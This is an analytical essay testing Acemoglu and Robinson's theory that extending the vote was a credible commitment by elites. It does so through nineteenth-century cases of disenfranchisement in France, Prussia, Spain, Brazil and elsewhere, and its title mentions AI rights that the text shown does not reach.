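# When voting rights are taken back: what disenfranchisement shows about legal rights as binding promises, and about rights for AI systems

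## The claim under test: the vote as a promise that is hard to take back

The franchise is the legal right to vote, and the body of people who hold it. Disenfranchisement means removing the vote from people who held it, by law or in practice. Histories of democracy mostly describe the franchise growing. Britain enlarged its electorate in 1832, 1867 and 1884, France adopted universal male suffrage after its revolution of 1848, and Sweden and Germany became full democracies as the First World War ended. But governments have also taken the vote back, sometimes soon after granting it. In 1850, new restrictions in France took the vote from 2.8 million men.

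These reversals bear on a well-known theory of why small, rich electorates gave the vote to much poorer people, who were likely to use it to tax them. In Britain, taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 per cent in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000) argued that the rich extended the vote to prevent a revolution, and that they gave votes instead of money because the poor would not have believed a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson, partly for this work.

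On this account, the vote solves a commitment problem. A promise is not believable if the person making it will later gain by breaking it and nothing will stop them. A ruling group facing a riot has good reason to offer cheap bread and equally good reason to withdraw the offer once the crowd has gone home, and the crowd can foresee this. A commitment device makes a promise believable by making it impossible to break or by leaving the promiser worse off for breaking it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) illustrates this with a small model, solved under two assumptions. If the two sides can sign an enforceable contract over future taxes and transfers, the elite never grant democracy, however strong the threat. If no court would enforce such a contract, the elite grant democracy in its place whenever the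 masses would otherwise revolt.

The theory also depends on a distinction between de jure and de facto power. De jure power is what legal and political institutions assign, such as a vote or a seat in parliament. De facto power comes from money, organization, weapons or control of land and jobs, regardless of the law. In the German Empire every man over 25 could vote, but landlords controlled the voting in the countryside. A crowd that can bring down a government has de facto power that day but may have no de jure power. In the lectures *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, Acemoglu (2026) describes democratization as turning the power of a crowd, which tends to be temporary, into power conferred by formal institutions, which tends to last.

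### How the model works

The 2000 paper models this as an endlessly repeated game between a rich elite and a poor majority. The elite hold political power at the start. Everyone owns some capital (land, machinery, skills), and each poor person owns less than the average. Capital earns a return A in the market and a lower return B in home production, which the state cannot tax. Nobody wants a tax rate above (A − B)/A, because people would then move their capital into home production and the state would collect nothing. The state pays out all its tax revenue in equal shares.

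Each period runs in a fixed order:

1. Both sides learn whether a revolution is feasible. It is with probability q, and the odds do not depend on what happened in the period before.
2. The elite either extend the franchise or keep power and set the tax rate themselves.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolution always succeeds, leaves the elite with nothing and destroys part of the economy for good.
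4. If there is no revolution and the poor have the vote, they set the tax rate, since they are the majority.

In a calm period, the elite tax nobody and share nothing. In a dangerous period, they can keep the peace either by taxing themselves to pay the poor a transfer or by extending the vote to the poor. They prefer the transfer whenever it works, because it costs them money only in dangerous periods, whereas a poor electorate will tax them in every period.

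Whether the transfer works depends on q. Let H be average capital and h the capital of a poor person. At the highest workable tax, a poor person gains T = (A − B)(H − h) per period compared with no redistribution. Let β be the discount factor, the weight people give to next period's income relative to this period's. A permanent vote is worth T/(1 − β). Transfers that arrive only when revolution is feasible are worth T(1 − β(1 − q))/(1 − β). The difference is the discounted value of the transfers not made in calm periods, and it grows as q falls.

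In an illustration with invented numbers, β is 0.95 and a revolution would be worth 12T to each poor person. A permanent vote is worth 20T, so it prevents the revolution. If the chance q that danger returns in any period is 0.1, the best the elite can offer in transfers is worth 2.9T, and the poor revolt. Transfers reach 12T only when q rises to about 0.58. Acemoglu and Robinson call this kind of threshold q*. Below it, the poor know that the money will stop soon after they disperse, so even the largest payment the elite can make today is too small.

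Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a well-organized working class that can often threaten revolution is less likely to get the vote, because the continuing threat makes the elite's promise of future transfers credible without it. They apply this to Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe and built a welfare state in the 1880s without making its parliament sovereign. Britain and France, where labour was weaker, extended the franchise.

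Reputation reduces the need for the vote but does not remove it. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson allow the poor to threaten revolution at the next opportunity if transfers stop in calm times. With such threats, transfers keep the peace at somewhat lower values of q. But the threat loses much of its force because an elite that stops paying can always wait until danger returns and then extend the franchise. The poor will accept, since they prefer democracy to the destruction a revolution would cause.

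### The assumption that carries the result

All of this treats the vote as permanent. Acemoglu and Robinson explicitly assume that voting rights, once extended, "cannot be rescinded", and that the economy remains a democracy for ever. They defend this in a footnote, where they grant that coups happen but argue that once people have the vote and political parties have formed, it is relatively hard for any group to shut the rest out.

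The obvious objection draws on an older argument about institutions. In *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, the political scientist William Riker (1980) called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". He was writing about majority rule in general, but his argument can also be applied to the vote. If an institution is only a preference that has become fixed for a while, people who come to want a different policy will come to want a different institution too. A group that cannot commit itself to a policy should therefore be equally unable to commit itself to an institution.

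The objection defeats the model's argument if the elite can take back the vote at no cost. The elite would extend the franchise in each dangerous period and cancel it in the next calm one. The poor would collect T in dangerous periods and nothing in between, just as they do with temporary transfers. With danger in one period out of ten, the vote would be worth 2.9T instead of 20T, and it would prevent no revolution that temporary transfers could not. So the vote differs from these transfers only because reversing it is costly, and the model assumes that cost instead of deriving it.

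The footnote is therefore the real reply to Riker, and later work expands on it. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) describes democracy as "more difficult to reverse" than a policy because it brings a set of institutions and greater involvement by citizens. The Academy adds that parties and trade unions invest in the new order, so their members have a reason to fight for it, and that the masses have better control of the army under democracy. Ordeshook's *Constitutional stability* draws on a related idea from the philosopher Russell Hardin, that a constitution can enforce itself if it works as a means of coordinating people rather than as a contract that needs an outside enforcer. On that view, a public rule about who votes gives its supporters a common signal for when to resist.

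This is a good reply, but it changes what the theory claims. Newly enfranchised people, rather than the law, now make the promise binding, through organizations that can make it hard to exclude them, so the promise again depends on de facto power. *The Rules of the Game* (Shepsle, 2016) describes a view of institutions that fits this reading, in which the rules are part of a larger equilibrium of behaviour and last as long as people have reason to keep to them. Timing is also a problem, because parties and unions take years to build. A new electorate is least organized just after the grant, which may also be when the danger of revolution is receding and the elite are most tempted to take the vote back.

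The Academy's one piece of evidence for durability is that all 27 countries that one dataset classes as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. This is weaker than it sounds because it compares only two dates, a century apart. A country that lost its democracy in between and later regained it, as Germany did after 1933, would still count as a democracy on both dates. The 2006 book acknowledges reversals more openly, naming Argentina, Brazil and Chile as places where democracy collapsed and modeling coups directly in its later chapters.

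Acemoglu and Robinson's 2018 correction, also titled *Why did the West Extend the Franchise?*, did not change the assumption. It concerns the paper's first proposition, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a published comment on the correction, makes clear. In the original proposition, the elite extended the vote with certainty whenever q was below q*. In the 2026 lectures, Acemoglu includes a third, middle range, in which the elite extend the vote only with some probability and revolutions sometimes occur.

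The illustrative numbers show why the middle range exists. Suppose danger comes in three periods out of ten. If the poor are sure of getting the vote next time, a transfer now plus the prospect of the vote is worth about 18T to them. That is worth more to them than a revolution, so they will wait, and an elite that knows this will withhold the vote. But if the poor expect the elite to withhold it every time, they expect only transfers, worth 6.7T, and they revolt. Neither expectation can hold for certain, and in the only equilibrium both sides act unpredictably. With these numbers, the elite is certain to grant the vote only if q is below about 0.06, far below the original cut-off of 0.58.

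The revision matters for history because it lets the model include cases where an elite gambles on delay and loses, but it doesn't affect whether a grant lasts. The lectures still treat the move to democracy as "for now irreversible", and Acemoglu lists why nobody reverses it among the questions the model leaves open. If anything, the middle range depends more on permanence, because there even the prospect of a future vote has to be enough to prevent unrest.

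### What a revocable vote is worth

It is easy to relax the assumption and see how much depends on it. Call the chance that a granted right is withdrawn or stops working, in each period, its revocation rate, and write it s. A vote that yields T per period and, once lost, never returns is worth

T / (1 − β(1 − s)).

When s = 0, the vote is permanent, as in the 2000 paper. The table uses the same invented numbers as before, a discount factor of 0.95 and a revolution worth 12T.

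| Revocation rate per period | Value of the vote | Does it prevent the revolution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20T | Yes |
| 1% | 16.8T | Yes |
| 3.5% | 12T | Only just |
| 5% | 10.3T | No |
| 20% | 4.2T | No |

The value of the vote falls steeply as the risk of losing it rises from zero. A 5 per cent chance of loss each period removes almost half of that value, and the grant stops preventing revolution at a rate of about 3.5 per cent. This threshold depends on what revolution is worth. If revolution were worth 15T, the rate would have to be below about 1.8 per cent, and if it were worth only 6T, a rate of 12 per cent would be low enough.

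The vote can prevent a revolution without being permanent. If a period is a year and s is 3 per cent, the vote still prevents the revolution, yet half of all such grants would be gone within 23 years and fewer than one in twenty would survive a century. People who discount the future only need a promise to hold for long enough. A list of failed grants therefore does not by itself refute the claim that the vote was a believable promise. It matters more how soon the grants failed and whether the people who accepted them could have foreseen this, because the relevant s is the one they expected when they decided not to revolt.

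The formula also makes two simplifications that make the theory look stronger. It holds s constant, whereas the commitment problem implies that reversal becomes more likely when the threat of revolution fades. It also treats s as independent of the conditions that led to the grant, which is doubtful. In the 2000 model, greater inequality makes it harder to prevent revolution with transfers, and so makes the vote more necessary. The 2006 book adds that greater inequality also makes democracy more likely to fall, since the elite have more to lose under it. The vote may therefore have been least secure in the societies where nothing else could have prevented revolution.

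### Four forms of reversal

A government can undo a voting right without abolishing it. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, point out that people break and reinterpret rules as well as revise them, and the history of the franchise has examples of each. Four forms of undoing a voting right are worth separating.

Repeal is the most obvious way to take back the vote. A legislature, a constitutional convention or a ruler acting by decree takes the vote from a class of people who had it, publicly and on a known date.

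New qualifications leave the legal right to vote in place but add conditions that many voters cannot meet, such as showing a tax receipt, passing a literacy test or meeting a residence requirement of several years. The people the law is meant to exclude lose their de jure power even if it never names them, and its drafters can deny that they intended to exclude anyone.

Under non-enforcement, the law still grants the right to vote, but the state is no longer willing to protect anyone who uses it. Officials may refuse to register voters or may miscount ballots, or the police may stand aside while employers and armed groups keep people from the polls.

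Capture is the hardest to see. In a captured democracy, people vote and officials count the votes honestly, but policy still favours the old elite, who use money, organization or control of jobs to make up for the power they lost in law.

Repeal, new qualifications and non-enforcement all raise s in the formula, though a loss through non-enforcement may be hard to date. Capture reduces T instead. In the illustration, a vote that nobody takes away but that delivers half the expected redistribution is worth 10T, and it fails to prevent the revolution, as does a vote with a revocation rate of 5 per cent. A count of repealed suffrage laws would not include capture.

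### What makes a case a fair test

Four facts about a case determine how much, if at all, losing the vote counts against the theory or keeping it counts in the theory's favor.

Acemoglu and Robinson's claim is about a ruling group that gives up its own power, so the first question about any case is who granted the vote. Sometimes an occupying army or a national government imposes a wide franchise on a local elite. That elite promised nothing, so it breaks no commitment of its own when it later takes the vote away. Such a case is weak evidence about why elites extend the franchise. It can still test the footnote, since parties form and excluding voters should become harder no matter who granted the vote.

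The bargain in the model requires that the elite extended the vote to avert a revolution, and whether they did is often disputed. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that some extensions fall outside their account. They attribute the enfranchisement of British women mostly to changed social attitudes, and they call the American evidence "more mixed". Their leading example is also contested. They quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, telling parliament that the principle of the 1832 reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and that their presentation of the evidence contains errors. Lizzeri and Persico, in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, accept that latent violence contributed to reform in Britain but question whether the danger was serious enough to have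 persuaded the elite by itself. Statistical studies across countries link revolutionary threats to reform, but they cannot establish why a particular parliament acted when it did.

The 1832 Act raises a further difficulty because it brought the electorate to 813,000 and left some 23 million people without a vote. According to the footnote that defends permanence, a partial extension that leaves the poor in a minority "has no commitment value". Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. That may be so, but the middle class that gains the vote and the rioters whose threat supposedly produced the reform are different parties to the bargain. A later reversal would have to be judged against what each was promised.

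The most telling cases are those in which the threat faded while the vote was still in force, because the commitment problem arises once the danger has passed and the elite no longer need to keep their word. If the vote outlasts the threat by decades, it has done something a transfer could not, but if the elite cancel it as soon as the unrest ends, it achieved little more than a transfer would have. A vote that survives under constant threat is much weaker evidence, since in the model an elite under constant threat would have kept paying transfers anyway.

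The last question is who took the vote back. The clearest case is when the elite that conceded the vote, or its political heirs, withdraws it. A foreign conqueror who abolishes elections has broken no domestic promise. Reversals in which some of the newly enfranchised took part are harder to classify. *Democratic Exclusion*, a dissertation on the right to vote in the United States, the United Kingdom and France, describes coalitions that changed electoral rules to extend the vote to some categories of people while restricting it for others. The 2000 model cannot represent this because it treats the poor as a single player with a single interest. Where one group of poor voters gained from the exclusion of another, the organizations that were supposed to make disenfranchisement difficult may have helped carry it out.

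## Voting rights withdrawn in Europe and Latin America, 1795 to 1896

In the century after the French Revolution, governments in Europe and Latin America gave the vote to large numbers of poor men and then took it back or made it worth much less. Only a few of these reversals come close to a fair test of the theory, and the best are those in France and Prussia after the revolutions of 1848. New or frightened governments there conceded the vote to armed crowds. Conservatives cut it back within about two years, once the army had beaten the crowds. In Latin America the link to revolution is much weaker, and the exclusions lasted far longer.

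### France and Ireland before 1848

France first gave most men the vote after an armed uprising. On 10 August 1792 a Paris crowd stormed the royal palace, and over the next two days the legislature dropped the tax requirement for voting and called elections to a new assembly, the Convention. In *Democratic Exclusion*, David Bateman estimates that this raised the number of men entitled to vote from 4.3 million to about 6 million. Voters chose some 50,000 electors, who then chose the deputies.

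The Convention went further in June 1793, with a constitution that gave a direct vote to Frenchmen over 21 with six months' residence. Bateman estimates that it would have created an electorate of about 7 million, a quarter of the population. That figure is inferred from the size of the population, and Meuriot notes in *La population et les lois électorales en France* (1916) that no document records how many men were on the rolls in those years. Nobody ever elected a deputy under this constitution, because the Convention, at war with much of Europe, suspended it in October 1793 until peace returned.

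In May 1795, after a winter of hunger, Parisian rioters broke into the Convention's hall demanding bread and the constitution of 1793. Troops disarmed the working-class districts, and in August the deputies adopted a different constitution, which again required voters to pay a direct tax. It exempted men who had fought for the Republic from the tax, suspended the votes of domestic servants and would later have required new voters to read and write. Bateman estimates that about 5 million men could vote under it, roughly a sixth fewer than in 1792. The poor lost more at the second stage of voting, in which electors chose the deputies. The number of men qualified to serve as electors fell from about 4.3 million to 1.5 million.

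The order of events fits the commitment problem, since the deputies discarded the wide vote three months after the army had suppressed the people who wanted it. But the case is an awkward test, because the vote of 1793 was never in force and so could not have created the parties and habits that are supposed to protect a franchise. Also, although a single assembly wrote both constitutions, the deputies in control in 1795 had overthrown and executed several of the men behind the first one, so they could regard the promise as one they had not made.

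Napoleon Bonaparte's constitution of 1799 restored the vote but gave it almost no power. It dropped the tax requirement, and some 6.5 million men could take part, but they only helped draw up lists of names from which an unelected Senate picked the legislators. The monarchy that followed him ended even this and limited voting to a small number of heavy taxpayers.

Many Irish tenants lost the vote in 1829, after some of them had used it against their landlords. *Redefining the Nation* (Bateman 2012) describes how Irish Catholics gained the vote in 1793, when the Crown needed soldiers for the war with France. Many qualified as "forty-shilling freeholders", smallholders whose land was worth two pounds a year, and Protestant landlords could generally rely on their tenants' votes. In 1828 the tenants of County Clare defied their landlords and elected Daniel O'Connell, a Catholic whom the law barred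 from sitting in Parliament. Parliament gave in the next year and admitted Catholics, but in exchange it disenfranchised the forty-shilling freeholders. The electorate of the Irish counties fell from more than 200,000 to fewer than 40,000.

This differs from the reversal described in the model, because unrest in Ireland was near its height in 1829. In a single settlement, Parliament made a concession that mainly benefited better-off Catholics and took the vote from poor ones. The relevant change was that the smallholders had begun to vote as they wished.

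### France, 1848 to 1852

In February 1848 another Paris crowd drove out King Louis-Philippe. Earlier that decade, his parliament had rejected a proposal to double the electorate. On 5 March a provisional government of republicans decreed a direct vote for all men over 21, and the electorate rose from 246,000 to more than 9 million. The constitution adopted that November confirmed the right "without regards to property", in Bateman's translation.

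Acemoglu and Robinson treat this as one of their main examples, and the danger of revolution was certainly real. But the vote came after a revolution rather than preventing one, and most of the men who issued the decree were not those who had refused reform. In the model, a revolution leaves the rich with nothing, whereas the old French elite lost office but kept its land, money and army connections. The case fits the theory only if the spring of 1848 is seen as a second bargain, in which property owners accepted the vote because armed workers still controlled the streets of Paris.

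If that was the bargain, it failed within four months. The first election, in April, drew a huge turnout, but the republicans did not win a majority and blamed the peasants (Crook, *Universal Suffrage as Counter-Revolution*, 2015). The provisional government had raised direct taxes by 45 per cent, which gave the peasants a reason to vote against it. In June the new assembly moved to close the workshops that provided relief work for the unemployed in Paris. Workers built barricades, and the army killed thousands of them in what became known as the June Days.

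The model rules this out, because in it the poor set the tax rate as soon as they can vote and so have no reason to rebel. In France, most of the poor lived in the countryside, and many of them voted for local landowners. The workers who had made the revolution found that other poor people could outvote them. The vote was therefore worth little to a Paris labourer from the start, before anyone took it away.

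After June 1848 there was little chance of another successful rising in Paris. Conservatives could have restricted the vote soon afterwards but waited almost two years, so the return of calm alone does not explain their timing. An electoral law of March 1849 (Bulletin des lois) gave the vote to men over 21 on easy terms, including only six months' residence. Conservatives won a large majority in the election that May, and the existing suffrage suited them well enough. Then, in the spring of 1850, radicals began winning by-elections in Paris. Bateman attributes the conservatives' alarm to the election of two of these radicals.

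The government introduced its bill in May. The constitution ruled out a property qualification, so the drafters used a residence requirement instead. A voter now had to prove that he had lived in the same place for three years, normally by his name on the tax lists. Men who lodged with an employer, and adult sons living at home, needed a declaration from the employer or parent. The law also excluded people convicted of rebellion, vagrancy, offences against religion or public morality, or breaches of the law on associations. The Spectator, a London weekly, explained that the bill would disenfranchise a great many republicans because French town workers moved so often. Journeymen in many trades customarily travelled from town to town.

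The interior minister, Pierre Jules Baroche, defended the bill on other grounds. According to The Spectator's summary of his speech, he argued that political uncertainty was paralysing commerce and that the six-month rule had given elections to a "floating mass" with no stake in local affairs. Adolphe Thiers, a former prime minister under Louis-Philippe and a leader of the conservative majority, spoke of the "vile multitude". Another supporter, in a press report from the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, blamed any weakness in the bill on the "fatal trammels of the Constitution", which the bill's drafters had respected too much. The constitution thus obliged the majority to use a residence test when some of them would have preferred something harsher, but the test still left millions of men without a vote.

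According to Bateman, just over 30 per cent of the national electorate lost the vote, with losses of 56 per cent in Paris and as much as 80 per cent in Lille, a textile city. Girollet, in *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*, gives 60 per cent for Paris but at most 15.43 per cent for Côte-d'Or, a mostly rural department in Burgundy. Girollet warns that the surviving tables do not allow a proper check and that officials may have manipulated the figures. Still, the difference between town and country is too large to be an accident of record-keeping, and we would expect it from a law aimed at urban workers.

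The French case does well on two of the criteria for a fair test and less well on the others. The threat of revolution had faded while the vote was in force, and the men who cut the vote included leading figures of the old elite. But that elite had not granted the vote. The defeat of the workers in June 1848 made it safe to restrict the vote, and the elite acted when the by-elections made it fear losing an election. In the model, democracy costs the rich money from the first day, and they would cancel it at the first opportunity. The French case is slightly different, because a vote that elects conservatives costs the rich very little, and they may leave it alone for years.

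It is hard to separate this from ordinary party advantage, because in Paris in 1850 workers and the opposing party's voters were largely the same people. Karl Marx, in *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), saw the law as an act of class struggle, while the writer in The Spectator saw one party removing another party's voters.

Acemoglu and Robinson defend permanence in a footnote by arguing that parties make voters hard to shut out, but this case fits that argument less well. Republicans organized against the bill, and about half a million people signed petitions, but Republican leaders urged their supporters not to rise and there was no insurrection. Two years may have been too little time to build effective resistance, especially since the government had spent much of it closing political clubs. Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024) provide evidence that voting builds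 the capacity to resist. Before 1848, the share of men who could vote in French local elections jumped at certain thresholds, so otherwise similar communes had different levels of suffrage. Communes with wider suffrage later showed more interest in public affairs, a greater capacity for collective action and more opposition to autocracy. This supports the mechanism in the footnote, but it also suggests that a newly granted vote has little of this protection.

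The men who lost the vote got it back from Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte, a nephew of Napoleon I and a rival of the assembly. He had won the presidency in December 1848 with about three-quarters of the votes, but the constitution did not allow him a second consecutive term. Although his own ministers had introduced the law of 31 May 1850, he asked the assembly to repeal it in November 1851, in a message reported in a contemporary news digest on Dickens Journals Online. "No one foresaw the suppression of 3,000,000 electors," he told the deputies, adding that two-thirds of those electors were peaceful country people.

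He also objected that the deputies, by shrinking the electorate, had made it more likely that they would choose the next president themselves. A candidate needed at least 2 million votes to be elected by the people, and otherwise the choice passed to the assembly. That was one-fifth of the electorate with 10 million men on the rolls, but nearly one-third with 7 million. He added that a parliament elected by everyone would have a better claim to revise the constitution, and he needed it revised to stay in office.

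The assembly refused, by 355 votes to 348. A week later it agreed to a two-year residence rule in a bill on local elections, so some members were apparently reconsidering. On 2 December the president sent in troops and issued a decree that dissolved the assembly and restored universal suffrage. Later that month, in a vote for which the authorities printed only "yes" ballots, about 7.5 million men approved his coup and some 650,000 voted against it.

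In law, the disenfranchisement lasted eighteen months, but the restored vote was much weaker. The new legislature of 261 deputies had few powers, the president could dissolve it, and prefects promoted official candidates. Marx had described a state with more than half a million officials, on whom a great many livelihoods depended, and Louis-Napoleon now controlled that state without answering to a parliament. Bateman notes that elections became more competitive, and the legislature more powerful, as the Second Empire went on. But for most of the 1850s, the right to vote was secure and gave Frenchmen hardly any say in taxation or anything else.

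The episode also shows rivalry within the elite, which the 2000 model leaves out by treating the elite as a single player. By removing three million voters, the majority gave a competitor a popular cause and left itself with fewer defenders. When the elite is divided, withdrawing the vote may be risky even if the poor cannot resist, because one faction can always offer to restore it, though that faction then decides how much power the restored vote carries.

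### Prussia's three classes

Prussia is a better test than France if what matters most is that the same ruler made and broke the promise, because Frederick William IV was king before, during and after the revolution. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *The rich are more equal than others*, fighting in Berlin in March 1848 forced him to make concessions. In April his government called elections in which nearly all men over 24 could vote, again through electors. By November his troops were back in the capital. In December he dissolved the elected assembly and issued his own constitution, which at first kept the broad suffrage. When the next chamber also caused him trouble, he dissolved it too, and on 30 May 1849 he replaced the electoral law by decree.

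The new system let almost every man keep his vote but made the votes unequal. In each district, officials ranked the voters by the direct tax they paid. The highest taxpayers who together paid a third of the district's total formed the first class, the men who paid the next third formed the second, and the rest formed the third. Each class chose a third of the electors, who then chose the deputy. Men voted aloud in public, where an employer or landlord could hear.

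In 1849 the first class held 4.7 per cent of the voters, the second 12.6 per cent and the third 82.7 per cent. A man in the first class therefore had about 17.6 times as much influence over the choice of electors as a man in the third. Even if the poor majority in the third class all voted the same way, their electors would be outnumbered two to one by those of the other two classes.

The king's decree does not fit neatly into any of the four forms of reversal. He repealed equal voting openly and on a known date, but hardly anyone lost the right to vote. In the formula for the value of a vote, the decree lowered T, a poor voter's expected yearly gain, by changing the law. Equal voting had lasted just over a year. The king did not wait for complete calm before repealing it. Revolts against his allies elsewhere in Germany were still going on that May, and Prussian troops put them down over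 the summer. Three-class voting survived until the revolution of November 1918.

In *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, Becker and Hornung studied every recorded vote in the Prussian parliament between 1867 and 1903. They found that members from constituencies with more unequal voting tended to support more liberal policies, contrary to the usual view that landed aristocrats captured the system. The poor did not necessarily benefit, because liberalism in that period had more to do with commerce and the rule of law than with taxing the rich. The decree protected wealth of all kinds, and in an industrializing district the first class could be full of factory owners. Over time, much of the protected wealth came to belong to people who disagreed with the landowners.

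### Spain and France in the 1870s

After revolutions were defeated in Spain and France in the early 1870s, both countries had conservative governments that disliked the existing wide male suffrage. Spain restricted it, while France mostly left it in place.

In September 1868 Spanish generals rebelled against Queen Isabella II, and revolutionary committees took over many towns and called for universal suffrage. In November the provisional government gave the vote to men over 25, which increased the electorate from about 400,000 to nearly 4 million. Over the next six years Spain had a foreign king, a republic and several armed risings, until the army restored the Bourbon monarchy at the end of 1874.

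The new regime's leader, Antonio Cánovas del Castillo, thought universal suffrage incompatible with property, but he used it for the election of 1876, which his interior minister managed without difficulty. He did not restrict it until December 1878. The new law gave the vote to men who paid at least 25 pesetas a year in land tax or 50 in business tax, and to some categories of educated men. It cut the electorate to about 850,000.

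Spain meets the conditions fairly well. It granted the vote after a revolution, the danger had passed by 1878, and the men who withdrew the vote represented the property owners it threatened. Spain is a weaker case than Prussia in one respect, because Cánovas had opposed the promise from the start.

Spain's Liberal government restored universal male suffrage in 1890, when nobody was threatening revolution, and the electorate rose to nearly 5 million. The Liberals had promised the measure to attract democrats and moderate republicans. It carried little risk, because Liberals and Conservatives were taking turns in office by agreement. The interior ministry decided in advance how many seats each party would win, and local bosses called caciques produced the votes. The two parties restored the vote while controlling elections, much as Louis-Napoleon had done, though he had not shared that control.

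The French case began in a similar way. Monarchists won a landslide in the national election of February 1871. In May the army destroyed the Commune, a revolutionary government that had held Paris for two months, and killed thousands of its supporters. Bateman finds hostility to universal suffrage in every political camp at the time. Many republicans remembered that peasants had voted for Louis-Napoleon, and socialists remembered that elected governments had shot workers in 1848 and 1871. Conservatives spent about two years on plans to restrict the vote. If elites take back the vote whenever the danger passes, we would expect them to have done so in France.

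In March 1874 The Spectator reported that a French parliamentary committee had proposed a bill to raise the voting age to 25, which alone would exclude about a million and a half men. The writer thought the measure was meant to cripple the moderate republicans who followed Thiers, who had himself helped lead the effort to restrict the vote in 1850. In the end the assembly took the vote only from soldiers on active service, who did not recover it until the 1940s.

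Bateman argues that the vote survived because Frenchmen had come to regard it as part of citizenship, so a politician who proposed to restrict it could expect to suffer politically. Conservatives had to present their plans as merely "organizing" the suffrage, and once they had accepted the principle, they could do little against it. The Spectator's writer gave a more practical reason, that the bill would drive three million men towards the Bonapartists and the Communists. This had already happened in 1851, as every deputy knew. The writer also observed that universal suffrage had on the whole proved conservative, which gave people with property less reason to fear it.

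These explanations are compatible, and two countries are too few to choose between them. By 1874 Frenchmen had been voting for 26 years, under a republic and an empire, with one short interruption. Spaniards did not have a comparable period of practice by 1878. This difference gives some support to the idea that a franchise becomes harder to remove as it ages, even if much of the protection came from competition within the elite and little from the organized working class that Acemoglu and Robinson had in mind.

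### Literacy tests in Latin America

Latin America's wide franchises were older, and few of them were concessions to a revolutionary crowd. The closest case was New Granada (now Colombia), where Liberals took power in 1849 with noisy support from clubs of urban artisans. The constitution of 1853 gave a direct and secret vote to all men over 21 and to younger married men. Many Liberals supported this on principle, and many Conservatives accepted it because they expected rural voters to follow the priests and landowners.

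Later events do not fit the model. In 1854 a general seized power with the artisans' backing. The leaders of both parties joined forces to defeat him and deported several hundred of his supporters. The urban threat was gone by the end of the year, but the right to vote remained. In 1856 Colombians used it to elect a Conservative president, and the Liberals in turn began to doubt it. When they regained power, their 1863 constitution let each state decide who could vote, and several states imposed literacy or property tests.

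A coalition of Conservatives and dissident Liberals restricted the national vote in 1886, after another civil war. Under the new constitution, any man with a lawful occupation could still vote for town councils and departmental assemblies. To vote for the lower house of Congress, or for the electors who chose the president, he had to be able to read and write, or else have an income of 500 pesos a year or real estate worth 1,500. Poor men who could not read and write therefore lost their say over national taxes and the army. A reform ended the restriction in 1936. This case is weak evidence for or against the theory, because more than thirty years separated the grant of the vote from the national restriction, and different coalitions were responsible for each.

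Brazil's reversal was the largest in proportion. Under the constitution of 1824, free men with a modest income could vote in the first stage of indirect elections, whether or not they could read. In the early 1870s more than a million men had this right. The law of January 1881, named after the Liberal prime minister José Antônio Saraiva, abolished the first stage and let voters choose deputies directly. It kept the income requirement at much the same level but demanded documentary proof, which most labourers and small tenants could not produce. It also required new voters to be literate. About 150,000 men qualified, and little more than 100,000 voted in the parliamentary election of 1886.

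The 1881 law took the vote from around nine in ten of the men who had been able to vote at all, in a country where the 1872 census had found that more than four in five people could not read. The same law can also be described as an extension of voting rights. Before 1881, only the few tens of thousands of men chosen as electors voted directly for members of parliament, and afterwards several times as many did. The law also opened elected office to non-Catholics and former slaves.

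Revolution caused neither the grant of voting rights in Brazil nor their withdrawal. An emperor had issued the constitution of 1824 on his own authority, and the law of 1881 did not cancel a concession to the poor. The Brazilian case tests the claim that people who have voted for a long time become difficult to exclude. Brazilians had been voting for more than half a century when the law passed, yet they put up almost no resistance. Most had voted as followers of a local patron, who brought them to the polls and could do without them later, and they had not formed organizations of their own.

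Peru took the vote away from illiterate men in the 1890s. Its constitution of 1860 had let men vote if they could read and write, ran a workshop, owned land or paid any tax. A constitutional amendment of 1895 left literacy as the only test, and an electoral law of 1896 introduced direct elections. The people most affected were Quechua- and Aymara-speaking peasants in the highlands. The government behind the reform had taken power by armed revolt in 1895, with irregular fighters drawn largely from the countryside. But it had not offered illiterate men the vote in return for peace, since their right to vote came from much earlier rules.

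### Where fraud made restriction unnecessary

Several Latin American governments left the right to vote in place and controlled the elections instead. Mexico's constitution of 1857 gave the vote to men who earned an honest living, whatever their education, and Porfirio Díaz kept that rule while having himself repeatedly re-elected until 1910. Colombians under the constitution of 1863 had a saying that whoever counted the votes won the election.

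Argentina is the best-documented example. Illiterate Argentines had long voted, often through clientelist networks, in which party agents traded jobs and favours for votes (Cendon Bóveda 2025, *Democratisation and the Adoption of Compulsory Voting*). In 1910 only 21 per cent of eligible citizens voted. The governing conservatives had no need to exclude the poor, because few people voted and party machines controlled many of those who did. Chilean landlords had similar control over their peasants' votes.

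For an elite, fraud has some advantages over disenfranchisement. It needs no debate in parliament, it gives opponents no date to commemorate, and a government can use as much or as little of it as it needs.

One reason Brazilian and Peruvian politicians changed the law is that fraud hurt them as well as the poor. In Brazil the party in office controlled the police and the polling stations and almost always won, so whichever party was out of power had cause to complain. Reformers in both parties blamed dependent voters, whom local bosses could march to the polls. They hoped that removing these voters would make elections between gentlemen more honest, but fraud continued.

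Argentine reformers faced much the same problem in 1912, but they made voting secret and compulsory rather than restricting it. Cendon Bóveda explains this partly as a way to curb fraud and partly as an attempt by those in power to limit their losses. Illiterate men continued to vote, and conservative parties continued to rely on them, since party agents could lawfully hand out ballots before election day. Corruption alone therefore does not explain why a government would disenfranchise the people whose votes it had corrupted, and the Brazilians also had to believe that such people ought not to vote.

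### Party advantage and the capacity to vote

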